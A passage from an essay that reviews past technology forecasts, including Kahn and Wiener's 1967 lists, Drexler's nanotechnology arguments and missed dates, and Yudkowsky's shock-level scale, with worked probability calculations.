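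According to Muehlhauser, the judges differed greatly in how many of the forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as direct satellite broadcasting, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Other items combine several claims, such as item 51, which covers permanent manned satellites, lunar installations and interplanetary travel. By the end of 2000 a crew was living on a space station, but nobody was living on the Moon. A grader has to decide how to count such a partial success, and the same problem arose later in the dispute over Ray Kurzweil's predictions.

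The averaging rule adds a difficulty of its own. If seven judges answered "Okay" and one answered "Not Yet", the average would be

$$\frac{7\times 2 + 3}{8} = 2.125,$$

and the item would fail, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. Four answers of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" average exactly 2, so that item would pass with the panel evenly split. Muehlhauser notes that one should not strictly average grades of this kind but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. It could matter for borderline items, and a majority vote might have produced a somewhat higher total.

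Some good judgements about possibility also count as misses because of the deadline. Item 68 was "recoverable boosters for economic space launching". In 2000 the space shuttle's boosters were recoverable, but launching it was far from economical. Since 2017 SpaceX has routinely reused boosters to cut the cost of launches. A panel meeting today might pass the item, though Kahn and Wiener would still have been wrong to expect it by the end of the twentieth century.

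None of this rescues them from the charge of overconfidence. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an arrival as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their score was

$$0.45\,(0.9-1)^2 + 0.55\,(0.9-0)^2 = 0.45.$$

Someone who answered "50%" to all hundred items would have scored 0.25. It is harder to say whether 45 correct forecasts was a poor result because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items.

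### Why forecasts about computers did better

The accuracy of the forecasts varied widely between fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) divided them into nine groups, including materials, defence, aerospace and health, and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50%.

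Albright's explanation is that computing already had sustained trends in 1967. Components were becoming more capable and cheaper, as Clarke had also noticed. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their work improved the components further. A forecaster could extend the trend to estimate when a computer would be cheap enough for an ordinary office, but there was no similar trend for human hibernation.

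This is persuasive, but it was easier to see afterwards. By 1967 passenger travel had also been getting faster for decades, and Kahn and Wiener listed "giant supersonic jets". That trend stopped with Concorde. The useful part of Albright's advice is therefore to look for falling costs that feed further progress, since a rising curve alone may level off.

Two other studies found a similar gap between fields. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* examined forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 and found the ones about information technology significantly more accurate than the ones about physical technology. Its average accuracy of 0.76 can't be compared directly with Kahn and Wiener's 45%, because the two figures measure different things. The study also reports that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had materialised or remained promising.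 Albright's panel would have rated a technology that was only promising "Not Yet".

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why. They found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Kahn and Wiener relied mainly on opinion for their tables, and the shared deadline made every item a prediction about timing.

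### Whether the labels carried information

A forecaster can be badly overconfident and still rank developments correctly by likelihood. If "very likely" items arrived more often than "less likely" ones, the labels were informative even though the percentages behind them were wrong.

The first eleven items of the second table allow a rough test. They are "true" AI, practical use of sustained fusion, artificial growth of limbs and organs, room-temperature superconductors, major use of rockets for transport, effective treatment for most mental illnesses, almost complete control of marginal changes in heredity, suspended animation, materials close to their theoretical maximum strength, mammals that breathe fluid, and direct input into human memory. On a strict reading, none of them had arrived by 2000. If these items had really had the same 45% chance as the first table's, and had succeeded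 or failed independently, the probability of eleven failures would have been

$$(1-0.45)^{11} \approx 0.0014,$$

or about one in 700. The panel may have been more generous than this strict reading, however. Suppose an equally strict grader would have passed only 30 of the first table's hundred items. With a 30% chance for each item, the probability of eleven failures rises to about 2%. Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

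A more lenient grader could weaken the result. By then, doctors had tried filling the lungs of premature babies with an oxygen-carrying liquid, laboratories had grown skin for patients, and drugs helped many people with mental illness. If all three counted as hits, the second table would have three out of eleven. If each technology had a 45% chance, there would be three or fewer hits about 19% of the time, so the test would no longer show much.

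Kahn and Wiener correctly expected that none of the ten items in the third table would arrive by 2000, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because items such as interstellar travel by then were easy to doubt in 1967.

So the labels probably carried some information, but perhaps not about timing. Many items in the second table are more ambitious versions of items in the first. For example, the first lists hibernation for months and computers that assist with intellectual work, while the second lists suspended animation for centuries and "true" AI. Anyone could put the harder version in the less likely table without knowing when either would arrive. The first table also has more items that could hardly fail, such as "new techniques in adult education", which raise the hit rate of the "very likely" label without testing the forecasters' judgement.

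## Drexler's nanotechnology: an argument for possibility and the dates attached to it

Kahn and Wiener relied on expert opinion and rarely explained why a technology on their lists should work. The American engineer Eric Drexler tried to answer that question by calculation. He introduced general readers to the molecular assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), then worked out how machinery built with atomic precision might perform in the much more technical *Nanosystems* (1992). He called his method exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show what people could build long before they have the tools to build it.

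Drexler also predicted when some of these machines would arrive. Even his critics have found few clear errors in the physics, but several of his predicted dates have passed without the machines being built.

### How exploratory engineering works

The third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, "Predicting and Projecting", argues that nobody can foresee the content of a scientific discovery, because knowing it would mean having already made it. But an engineer can design a machine on paper and calculate how it would behave, using laws and materials that physicists already understand. Drexler's historical example is Leonardo da Vinci, who could design sensible machines from gears and bearings he understood but failed with aircraft because he had no science of aerodynamics.

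The chapter then discusses what is possible, achievable and desirable. Natural law limits what is possible, while what is achievable also depends on present circumstances and how technologies develop. These two categories are close to physical possibility and technical feasibility, and exploratory engineering is a method for assessing physical possibility.

The method starts from accepted physics and assumes no new discoveries. The engineer picks a design because it is easy to analyse, even if a more complicated one would perform better, and then adds wide safety margins. If a calculation could be wrong by a factor of ten, the part should be able to bear a hundred times its expected load. Finally, the engineer claims only that some device of this kind could work at least this well, though the machines people eventually build may look quite different.

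Drexler's favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, whose rocket equation showed where Bickerton had gone wrong about the Moon. *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Drexler describing the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". Chemists of Tsiolkovsky's day knew how much energy hydrogen releases when it burns in oxygen, which limits the exhaust speed to about five kilometres a second. Even at three, a rocket with enough fuel could leave the Earth, so the conclusion holds even for a very poor engine. The first satellite was launched 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published, but his calculation would have been just as correct if the launch had come much later.

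Drexler's first paper on molecular engineering, in 1981, shows why choosing an easy design matters. Biochemists could not then predict how a natural protein, a long chain of smaller molecules, would fold into its working shape. Drexler argued that a designer could avoid this problem by choosing only chains that fold strongly and predictably. He was right, and by 2006 designing and making a new protein took weeks (Drexler 2006, in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book). David Baker, a pioneer of protein design, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

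The assembler needs a longer argument. Heat makes every part of a machine jiggle, and a molecular machine has to bring a reactive molecule to one site without hitting the next, perhaps a quarter of a nanometre away. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) If the machine's arm behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the typical sideways wobble of its tip is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k}},$$

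where T is the absolute temperature and k with the subscript B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the wobble is about 0.02 nanometres. The probability that the tip strays more than a distance R from its target is

$$P = e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

P is about six in a billion when R is half the distance to the next site. Doubling the stiffness squares this probability, which brings it below one in ten thousand trillion, so a designer can get a very wide margin fairly easily. An arm with a hundredth of the stiffness would stray that far most of the time. This is one reason Drexler preferred hard materials such as diamond to the soft proteins of living cells.

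Drexler uses similar reasoning for his claims about speed. He expects a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products in hours or less, because its small mechanical arms have only tiny distances to cover. Suppose an arm consists of five million atoms and adds a million atoms a second to its product. It handles its own mass in five seconds. If such arms make up only a thousandth of the factory's mass, the factory handles its own mass in 5,000 seconds, or a little under an hour and a half. The claim therefore holds even if most of the machine is pipes, supports and cooling.

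All of this assumes, however, that the arm can place a million atoms a second and put nearly all of them in the right place. The formula for the wobble covers only one kind of mistake, because even if the arm reaches the right site, the molecule may react in the wrong way or stick to the tool.

A long argument also has many places to fail. In a foreword to the book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compared reasoning about the far future to building a very tall, slender tower, and praised Drexler for supporting each important conclusion in several ways. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being sound. The whole argument is then sound with a probability of

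$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If each step has two independent supports of that quality, and either one is enough, each step has a 99% chance of holding and the whole argument has about a 90% chance. These figures apply only if the supports are independent, which two designs for a molecular arm would not be if both needed the same untested chemistry.

### From "possible" to "eventually"

Even if Drexler is right about the physics, someone still has to explain why people would ever build such machines. Clarke and Kaku relied on the principle that whatever physics allows will happen. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

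The conjecture applies only if development continues, so a civilisation that collapses or gives up research is not a counterexample. It also covers important basic capabilities rather than particular machines. If people learned to make strong, atomically precise materials with modified bacteria, they could have the capability without ever building Drexler's factory.

Bostrom also notes that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might continue research in general but never develop the one technology that an important capability requires.

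In that last case the yearly chance of arrival shrinks as interest fades, so arrival need not become almost certain in the long run. The probability that the technology ever arrives is

$$F(\infty) = 1 - e^{-H},$$

where H is the sum of all the future yearly chances. Suppose the chance starts at 1% a year and falls by a fiftieth of its value every year. H is then only about 0.5, and the technology has a 39% chance of ever existing, even though it breaks no law of physics and research of other kinds goes on for ever. The conjecture amounts to a bet that important capabilities will not suffer this fate. That is plausible for capabilities that many people would pay for, but it contains no date, and Bostrom did not pretend that it did.

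### Smalley's fingers and the National Research Council

The chemist Smalley made the best-known attack on the assembler, which he said was physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction site. The fingers would be too fat to fit because they would themselves be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

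Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Cells contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which build proteins by bringing reactive molecules together in the right order, without gripping every atom. In an exchange of letters published in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry but pointed out that they work in water. He asked what could guide reactions for materials such as silicon or steel, which living things do not make. Drexler answered that a factory would hold molecules in place mechanically, with no liquid.

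Drexler said his exchange with Smalley showed that Smalley had refuted only ideas from the popular press. This seems half right. Smalley's argument about fingers fails, because ribosomes guide chemistry without them. But ribosomes show only that soft machines can work in water, and Drexler wanted hard machines that work dry. Smalley's request for the actual chemistry was reasonable, and other critics soon repeated it in more detail.

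The two men were also partly arguing about different machines. *Engines of Creation* had described tiny assemblers that could copy themselves, which popular fiction turned into swarms that consume the world. By 1992 Drexler had concluded that self-copying machines of that size were needlessly complex, and *Nanosystems* instead describes factories that could sit on a desk. Many people went on attacking or defending the earlier idea. A classification that lists "molecular assemblers" as a single item also conflates the two designs, even though the evidence for a free-floating robot differs from the evidence for a desktop factory.

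In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject at the request of Congress. It considered how well the proposed systems could control atoms, how often they would make errors, and how fast and efficient they would be. In Drexler's words, the committee found that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It also thought nobody could yet predict the best path for research, and it recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory.

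Drexler welcomed the report as the first competent judgement in twenty years. The committee was more favourable than Smalley had been, since it did not call the idea impossible. But the report also points to a limit on what exploratory engineering can achieve on its own. Safety margins protect a design against errors whose size the engineer can estimate. For chemical reactions that nobody has tried, the size of the possible error is uncertain, and more careful calculation with the same models may not reduce that uncertainty.

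### The missing route

The physicist Richard Jones objected mainly to the lack of a path to molecular nanotechnology. In a summary of his views from the mid-2000s, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he agreed that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, since living cells are full of them. He found no obvious errors or conflicts with physical law in *Nanosystems*, but said that many vital components were still "black boxes", whose function Drexler had described without working out what was inside. Jones also thought that Drexler's supporters underestimated the effects of heat and of the strong forces between very small surfaces, especially in machines meant to work at ordinary temperatures rather than in a cold vacuum.

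Above all, Jones saw "a huge gap in the implementation pathway". Even supporters disagreed about how to close it. Drexler favoured starting with soft molecules like those in cells, but it was unclear how soft machines would lead to hard ones. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to build diamond directly, by pressing reactive molecules onto a surface with a fine tip.

In the discussion beneath Jones's summary, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that promoted Drexler's ideas, replied that *Nanosystems* had never depended on diamond alone. He said that other strong solids might work, and that for many purposes the choice of chemistry mattered less than the ability to engineer systems. Philip Moriarty, a physicist whose work involved moving atoms, disagreed. He argued that each material has its own surface problems, and that diamond coated with hydrogen is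 one of the few whose surface atoms stay where a builder needs them. He compared the individual chemical steps to a computer's machine language, since even a good design is of little use if the steps beneath it don't work.

Moriarty added that IBM researchers had arranged single atoms on a surface about fifteen years earlier, but nobody had demonstrated any of the building steps outlined in *Nanosystems*, and he knew of no group that was trying. Another reader answered that a visionary should not have to supply the blueprint. That is a fair defence of Drexler's imagination, but a proposal needs a blueprint to count as technically feasible rather than only physically possible.

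Drexler gave two better answers in 2006. The first was a sketch of a route. Chemists could already fold strands of DNA into planned frameworks of a million atoms, designed proteins could attach to chosen places on such a framework, and the proteins could hold stiffer components. These are real techniques, and the sketch includes several early steps. It has much less detail on the later step at which a soft structure starts building hard ones, which Jones had identified as the difficulty.

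Drexler's other answer was that the work had not been funded. By his account, the organisers of the American nanotechnology programme, which began in 2001, invited no speakers on molecular manufacturing and spent nothing on it. He blamed popular stories about runaway robots, which he said had embarrassed the scientists who ran the programme. If so, the lack of progress may partly reflect a lack of effort. But researchers tend to avoid projects they consider hopeless, so a lack of funding can also result from the difficulty of the work. British public funders did give Moriarty a grant in 2008 to test some of the proposals for diamond. No assembler has followed, though one grant is a small test.

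Hanson's objection in *My Critique Of Drexler* was different, because he accepted almost all of the engineering. He called Drexler one of his heroes and agreed that physical law permits manufacturing far beyond today's. But he compared the technologies in between to a wide landscape, and seeing the far side doesn't show how fast anyone will cross it. Drexler's physics is equally consistent with technology improving at its present rate for a few more centuries before reaching its limits, or slowing to a tenth of that rate and continuing for millennia.

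Hanson then offered a guess. In the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, he thought, people had covered between 10% and 30% of the distance. If f is the fraction covered and the pace stays the same, the time remaining is

$$27 \times \frac{1-f}{f} \text{ years,}$$

which gives 63 years for 30% and 243 years for 10%. Hanson rounded this rather generously to "one to three centuries". The weak point is the fraction, because nobody has a scale on which to measure progress towards a machine that doesn't exist. One reader objected to the constant pace instead and expected machine intelligence to speed up the work. That reply is stronger now than it was in 2013, since AI systems do much more science, but it replaces a forecast about nanotechnology with one about AI.

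Hanson also complained that Drexler expected the change to come suddenly and argued for this only from the speed of the finished machines. He warned that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance," and noted that jet aircraft can circle the globe in a day or two, but that did not let the first industrial nation conquer the world.

### The dates

The 2006 letter shows how easily a calculation can lead into a forecast. Drexler proposed using molecular machinery to take carbon dioxide out of the air and compress it to the density of a liquid. He estimated that removing 100 parts per million from the whole atmosphere would take several terawatts of power for ten years. (A terawatt is a trillion watts.) One can check this without knowing anything about the machinery, because thermodynamics sets a minimum. For each mole of gas, the standard chemical unit of quantity, the work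 is at least

$$W = RT\ln\frac{1}{x} + RT\ln\frac{p}{p_0},$$

where R is the gas constant, x is the fraction of the air that is carbon dioxide, and the last term is the cost of compressing the gas from ordinary pressure to the pressure p at which it becomes liquid. The total is about 30 kilojoules. Removing 100 parts per million means handling some 18 million billion moles, so the minimum comes to about 1.7 terawatts over ten years. "Several terawatts" therefore allows for a machine that wastes half its energy or more. This is exploratory engineering at its best.

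In the next paragraph of the letter, Drexler relied on a trend to argue that such abilities "may arrive sooner than most would expect". He wrote that the basic capabilities of microelectronics and DNA technology had grown by factors of more than a billion in fifty years, while cars and houses had changed only moderately, and he expected molecular manufacturing to develop like the first two. He may have been right about the resemblance, but nothing in the calculation supports it, since the energy needed to compress carbon dioxide will be the same in 2030 and 2300.

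Drexler had extrapolated from a trend before. In a 1993 statement to the magazine *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of old predictions, he said that devices of molecular size would arrive around 2015. With such devices, "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket." The fastest supercomputer of 1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would do 60 million billion. A good phone in 2015 did a few hundred billion, which was faster than the best machine of 1993 but less than a hundred-thousandth of the speed of a million of them. Drexler had extended the trend in miniaturisation to its physical limit, and manufacturers were still well short of that limit in 2015.

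Two years later he contributed a broader set of forecasts to "Future Forecasts", a feature in the Extropians' magazine. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists the feature in the magazine's fifteenth issue. The other six contributors were the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonics organiser Stephen Bridge, FM-2030, the computer scientist Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective that graded the seven forecasters, and Drexler came last. He had expected all the developments in this table by 2026.

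| Drexler's forecast for 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete molecular assemblers | None exists, though chemists can fold DNA into planned shapes and laboratories can move single atoms |
| Revival of people in cryonic storage | Nobody has revived one; surgeons have transplanted rat kidneys after storage at very low temperature |
| Uploaded minds | None exists; researchers have mapped the connections in the brain of a fruit fly |
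| A substantial part of the economy in space | Nearly all economic activity takes place on Earth |

One later summary puts the economic activity outside the solar system. This is presumably a mistake, since a ship that left in 1995 would have had to travel at about a seventh of the speed of light to reach the nearest star by 2026.

The four forecasts are not fully independent. Drexler expected assemblers to make spacecraft cheap, repair the damage that freezing does to cells, and provide tools for studying the brain, so a delay in assemblers would delay everything else. The four errors in the table therefore come from one large mistake about timing.

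A ranking made today will nearly always favor the latest dates, including dates that may turn out to be much too late, because none of the technologies has arrived. The indefinite lifespans and asteroid-eating machines that the seven also dated don't exist either, so anyone who gave a date before now was wrong, while a contributor who said 2200 can't yet be marked wrong. Drexler's last place shows that he was more overoptimistic than his colleagues, but it doesn't show that they knew when these technologies would arrive.

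Other people's dates for nanotechnology have been no more accurate. In the mid-2000s Jones quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology as saying that a "fabricator within a decade is plausible". He called that timeline highly implausible even if scientists had already understood everything they needed. Kurzweil, in his endorsement of the 2006 edition, saw a clear road to the full realisation of Drexler's idea "over the next couple of decades", a period that has now passed.

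Drexler also combined claims about possibility with dates when he wrote about medicine. *Engines of Creation* described a thirty-year-old in 1986 whom steady medical advances would keep alive into the 2040s or 2050s, when cell repair might extend their life further. Drexler was about thirty himself, and critics have accused many forecasters of expecting life-saving technology to arrive within their own lifetimes.

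The Extropians had more success with computing. According to *Digital Cash*, the issue containing the forecasts was a 1995 special issue on electronic money. Bitcoin, the first widely used currency of that kind, appeared in 2009, and Tabarrok notes that all three likely candidates for its anonymous inventor belonged to the group. Drexler himself had expected a worldwide system of linked documents within about a decade of 1986, and the World Wide Web appeared within that period. He was not fully satisfied with it because it lacked a way for readers to see the best criticisms of a page, which he considered crucial. These cases fit Albright's finding that forecasts about computers and communication did much better than the rest.

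### Whether bad dates discredit good arguments

In a recent online discussion within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, one member recommended Drexler's later writing on AI. A critic brought up the 1995 forecasts and asked why anyone should care what Drexler says today. The critic said Drexler's persuasive arguments about the future had turned out badly wrong, yet he seemed to have lost no authority.

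The member who had recommended Drexler replied that he now rarely gives dates and that thirty years is a long time in which to change. The member also argued that Drexler's strength is describing what people could build, and that readers can check those arguments without deferring to him. If most of the technologies arrive within the next thirty years, Drexler will have been wrong by only a factor of two, which the member would count as mostly a success. The critic was confident that no more than one of them would arrive in that time.

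The factor of two understates the error. Machines that arrived in 2056 would have been of little help to someone who had planned a career, an investment or a cryonics contract around 2026. The figure also depends on the machines arriving by 2056, and the two sides disagree about whether they will.

On the larger question, each of them is partly right, and a short calculation shows why. Let q be the probability that someone first gives to a technology being feasible at all, and let p be the probability that it would have arrived by now if it were. After it fails to arrive, the probability that it is feasible should fall to

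$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}.$$

Suppose two people were each 90% confident that an assembler is feasible. Hanson, who thought that nanotechnology was probably centuries away, might have put the chance of a feasible assembler existing by 2026 at 5%. If he was one of the two, the lack of an assembler in 2026 lowers his confidence in feasibility to about 89.5%. If the other person put that chance at 90%, their confidence should drop to about 47%. Missed dates therefore count against feasibility, but mainly for people who believed in the dates. They have almost no effect on purely physical claims.

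The critic's point about authority depends on how much of an argument the reader can check. Readers can calculate the wobble of a stiff arm or the energy needed to compress carbon dioxide themselves, so Drexler's record is irrelevant to those answers. But they have to take his word that someone could fill in the black boxes in *Nanosystems*, and he has been too optimistic before about how soon people would do so.

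## Yudkowsky's shock levels: sorting ideas by how people react to them

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for much the same readers as Drexler and his critics, proposed a scale that grades people by how radical a future technology they can consider calmly. The levels run from 0 to 4, and a person's shock level is the highest one whose technologies no longer alarm or astonish them.

The name comes from Alvin Toffler's book *Future Shock* (1970), which argued that rapid change could damage people's health. A summary by the reference publisher EBSCO compares future shock to culture shock, except that the sufferer cannot return to a familiar past. Yudkowsky used the term for a milder reaction, the fright or disbelief people may feel when they hear about a technology that does not exist yet.

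### The five levels

| Level | Technologies | People comfortable with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology in everyday use | The average person, most journalists and politicians |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred, the frontier of technology as *Wired* magazine reported it | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
| 2 | Medicine that prevents death from ageing, interplanetary exploration, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
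| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading, intergalactic exploration | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | Superintelligence, the Singularity, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

The scale puts human-level AI at level 3 and superintelligence at level 4. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines the Singularity as the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and a Singularitarian as someone who thinks this is desirable and works to bring it about. That definition doesn't quite fit the scale, because a person can think calmly about superintelligence and still want nobody to build it, and Yudkowsky himself later called for a halt to its development.

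Level 4 would also include people with very different expectations. Some of the Singularitarians he describes expect economic growth fast enough to end poverty, while others expect machines to turn the whole planet into computers and upload everyone. Others think it is pointless to predict anything beyond the Singularity.

Yudkowsky did not expect technologies to arrive in the order of their shock levels. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself until it is far more intelligent. Yudkowsky feared that weapons based on nanotechnology would destroy humanity first, so he wanted to finish the AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. If the plan had worked, the AI, a level 4 technology, would have arrived before mature nanotechnology, a level 3 technology. The 2010 date was his estimate of the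 deadline for beating nanotechnology. He did not derive it from the scale, and he said it was not the most likely date.

The levels are an equally poor guide to what physics allows. Level 3 includes both human-level AI, for which the brain is an existence proof, and intergalactic voyages, which have no such proof. The grades also reflect how people reacted in 1999. Virtual reality was at level 1 then, but shops now sell headsets to families. Many people who have never heard of the Extropians talk to AI systems every day, so a program that holds a conversation, writes software and helps with research no longer shocks them much. Human-level AI may therefore have dropped a level or two.

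### A tool for choosing what to say

Yudkowsky wanted the scale mainly for persuasion. He hoped to recruit programmers and donors without frightening everyone else, and he used shock levels to decide how much to tell each audience. He explained in the plan that what matters is the level people are comfortable with, even though they may have heard of much stranger things. His general rule was to avoid jumps of more than two levels.

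An introductory article for readers at level 1 or 2 should therefore mention nanotechnology and AI but leave out godlike superintelligences. It could say that nobody can know what enhanced minds would do, but not that such minds might enhance themselves further. Readers of *Wired* and the technology site Slashdot could handle level 3 material. The general public was harder to write for, because one can hardly explain the Singularity below level 3, and Yudkowsky accepted that ordinary readers might have to jump three levels at once.

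Yudkowsky guessed that about a thousand people would have to read an article to produce one helpful Singularitarian. Among readers already at shock level 2 or 3, he expected the rate to be about one in a hundred. He based the first figure on experience with his own website, but admitted he wasn't sure how the rate varied with shock level.

To keep this withholding honest, Yudkowsky proposed a principle he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave things out, but a reader who later learns the rest should not feel that the first article was a lie. For example, a writer who expects superintelligences to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule may speak vaguely of help from minds greater than ours, but should not describe a future of a few clever people making scientific discoveries, because the writer doesn't believe in that future.

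In January 2000 Yudkowsky condensed this advice into ten mock commandments for the Extropian list. *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions* (Yudkowsky, 2000) told transhumanists to give an audience enough future shock to feel but not enough that it "runs screaming into the night". In the discussion that followed, someone with decades of experience writing for the public warned that most readers smirk and turn the page at any blunt announcement of ideas the list took for granted. *Re: Memetics: The 10 Suggestions*, a reply to that warning, asked whether anyone had seen a reader do this, and whether the limit was one shock level or two. Both questions also apply to Yudkowsky's two-level rule, which he gave no measurements to support.

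The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, recommended the scale to its readers. It advised people to look for the level they can face with "calm acceptance", which is probably the one where lower levels seem boring and higher ones look flaky. It added that it was not endorsing any level as "correct", and that careful wording can move people up the scale. If wording alone can raise someone's level, the level can hardly measure how much evidence they have seen.

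### From calm to fascination

Readers soon began to use the scale differently. In October 2000 a member of the Extropian list, Alex Future Bokov, suggested that New Agers score as high as Extropians but lack the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was meant to measure what people could "take in stride". By that standard he put New Agers at about level −3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids."

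But he conceded that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinates people. He wrote that he generally let readers decide such things, so he ought to revise the document "one of these days".

Calm and fascination are close to opposites. An enthusiast who has just discovered uploading and talks about nothing else would be at level 3 if the scale measured fascination, and perhaps at level 2 if it measured calm. The change of meaning is easy to understand, though, because a high level was bound to become a compliment in a group that admired startling ideas. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) had described the Extropian list at its best as very intelligent people throwing off "sparkles of concentrated future shock". He had also written, half joking, that Singularitarians could absorb some of the strangeness of their subject and use it to shock people at parties.

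Yudkowsky himself applied the scale loosely. In the same message to Bokov, he gave galactic exploration as an example of level 2, although the scale puts interplanetary travel at level 2 and intergalactic travel at level 3. A classification based on physics would have to separate interplanetary from galactic travel, because a trip to Mars takes months and a trip across the galaxy at the speed of light takes about a hundred thousand years. Shock levels sort ideas by people's reactions, so the border between levels depends on which ideas surprise people.

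"SL" followed by a number eventually became a casual way of saying how strange an idea is. In a much later online comment, for example, Bostrom mentioned reasoning from first principles "at SL4, or SL15, or whatever", although the scale has no level 15.

### Four technologies and two futurists

Peter de Blanc used the scale in yet another way in a post on LessWrong, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* (2010). He treated a high level as a belief that more powerful technologies will come, and observed that people's levels mostly go up as they learn more. He found this suspicious, because rational people should not be able to predict which way their own estimates will move. If p is someone's probability for an event today and p′ is the probability they will hold after reading a book about it, then

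$$E[p'] = p,$$

where E stands for the average over everything the book might contain. Suppose the person starts at 30% and thinks the book has an even chance of raising this to 50%. If it doesn't, it must lower the figure to 10%, so that the average stays at 30%. Someone who is sure that the book will raise the figure to 50% should be at 50% already.

De Blanc's explanation was that people picture a single future, a point estimate that includes every technology they consider more than 50% likely and leaves out the rest. He illustrated this with two imaginary futurists who each judge whether four technologies will arrive within a hundred years.

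| | Less informed futurist | Better-informed futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 20% | 70% |
| Faster-than-light travel | 20% | 8% |
| Psychic powers | 20% | 1% |
| Perpetual motion | 20% | 1% |
| Expected number of arrivals | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Technologies above 50% | None | One |
| Chance that none arrives | 41% | 27% |
| Chance that two or more arrive | 18% | 7% |

Both futurists expect the same number of these technologies on average, because each one's four probabilities add up to the same total. Yet the less informed futurist pictures a century with no new technology, while the better-informed one pictures a century with molecular manufacturing. De Blanc says we then call the first person "shock level 0" and the second "shock level 3".

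One of the people who replied worked out the chances in the table's last two rows. If the technologies arrive or fail independently, the chance that none arrives is the product of the four chances of failure:

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 0.92 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.27.$$

The less informed futurist thus gives a higher probability both to a century with no new technology and to a century with several. It would be odd to call this person the more cautious of the two, since giving perpetual motion a 20% chance means accepting a 20% chance that the laws of thermodynamics are wrong. Even the better-informed futurist's 1% is outrageously high, according to the same reply. The less informed futurist's verdict of "none" also depends on asking about each technology separately. If the question is how many will arrive, "none" and "exactly one" are equally likely,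 at 41% each.

De Blanc chose his numbers to make the totals match, but real people's totals might not. Learning about nanotechnology might raise someone's total, and learning about thermodynamics might lower it. The example shows that a person's level can rise while the amount of technology they expect stays the same, but not how often this happens. Another reply doubted that people do this rounding much, because most have never considered these possibilities. Someone who has never heard of molecular manufacturing, for example, has no estimate to round down to zero.

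### Whether a shock level is a belief

Several readers objected that de Blanc had changed the subject, because Yudkowsky's scale measures emotion. One drew an analogy to standing at the edge of a cliff every day for a month. People who do this can predict that they will be less afraid at the end without breaking any rule of rationality, since their beliefs about cliffs need not change. A former Singularitarian gave a more direct counterexample, having been comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen.

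This objection seems right about the scale as Yudkowsky defined it. But de Blanc was describing how people used it, and some did treat a higher level as a sign of better judgement. Yudkowsky later rejected that inference too, calling "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non-sequitur in *Eutopia is Scary*, a post arguing that even a good future would shock present-day people.

The former Singularitarian also asked who considers the higher levels more correct. If Alice is at level 4 and Bob is at level 0, Alice thinks Bob improves when he moves up, while Bob thinks Alice improves when she moves down. Since people move in both directions, the direction of a move is not evidence of who is right. This argument refutes the idea that higher levels are more correct, but not de Blanc's observation that levels mostly rise. He gave no data for that observation, and it may reflect which people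 he encountered. People whose interest in radical technology had grown were likely to be reading LessWrong, while those who had lost interest were likely to have left.

If levels do mostly rise, the replies offer ordinary reasons. Alice may know things that Bob doesn't, so she can predict how his views will change as he learns them. The rule about averages only forbids Bob to predict this from what he already knows. People also break the rule in everyday work. Programmers with decades of experience still underestimate how long a program will take, and their estimates climb as the project goes on. Another reader thought the subject itself moves levels only upward, because nobody discovers that something people are already doing is impossible.

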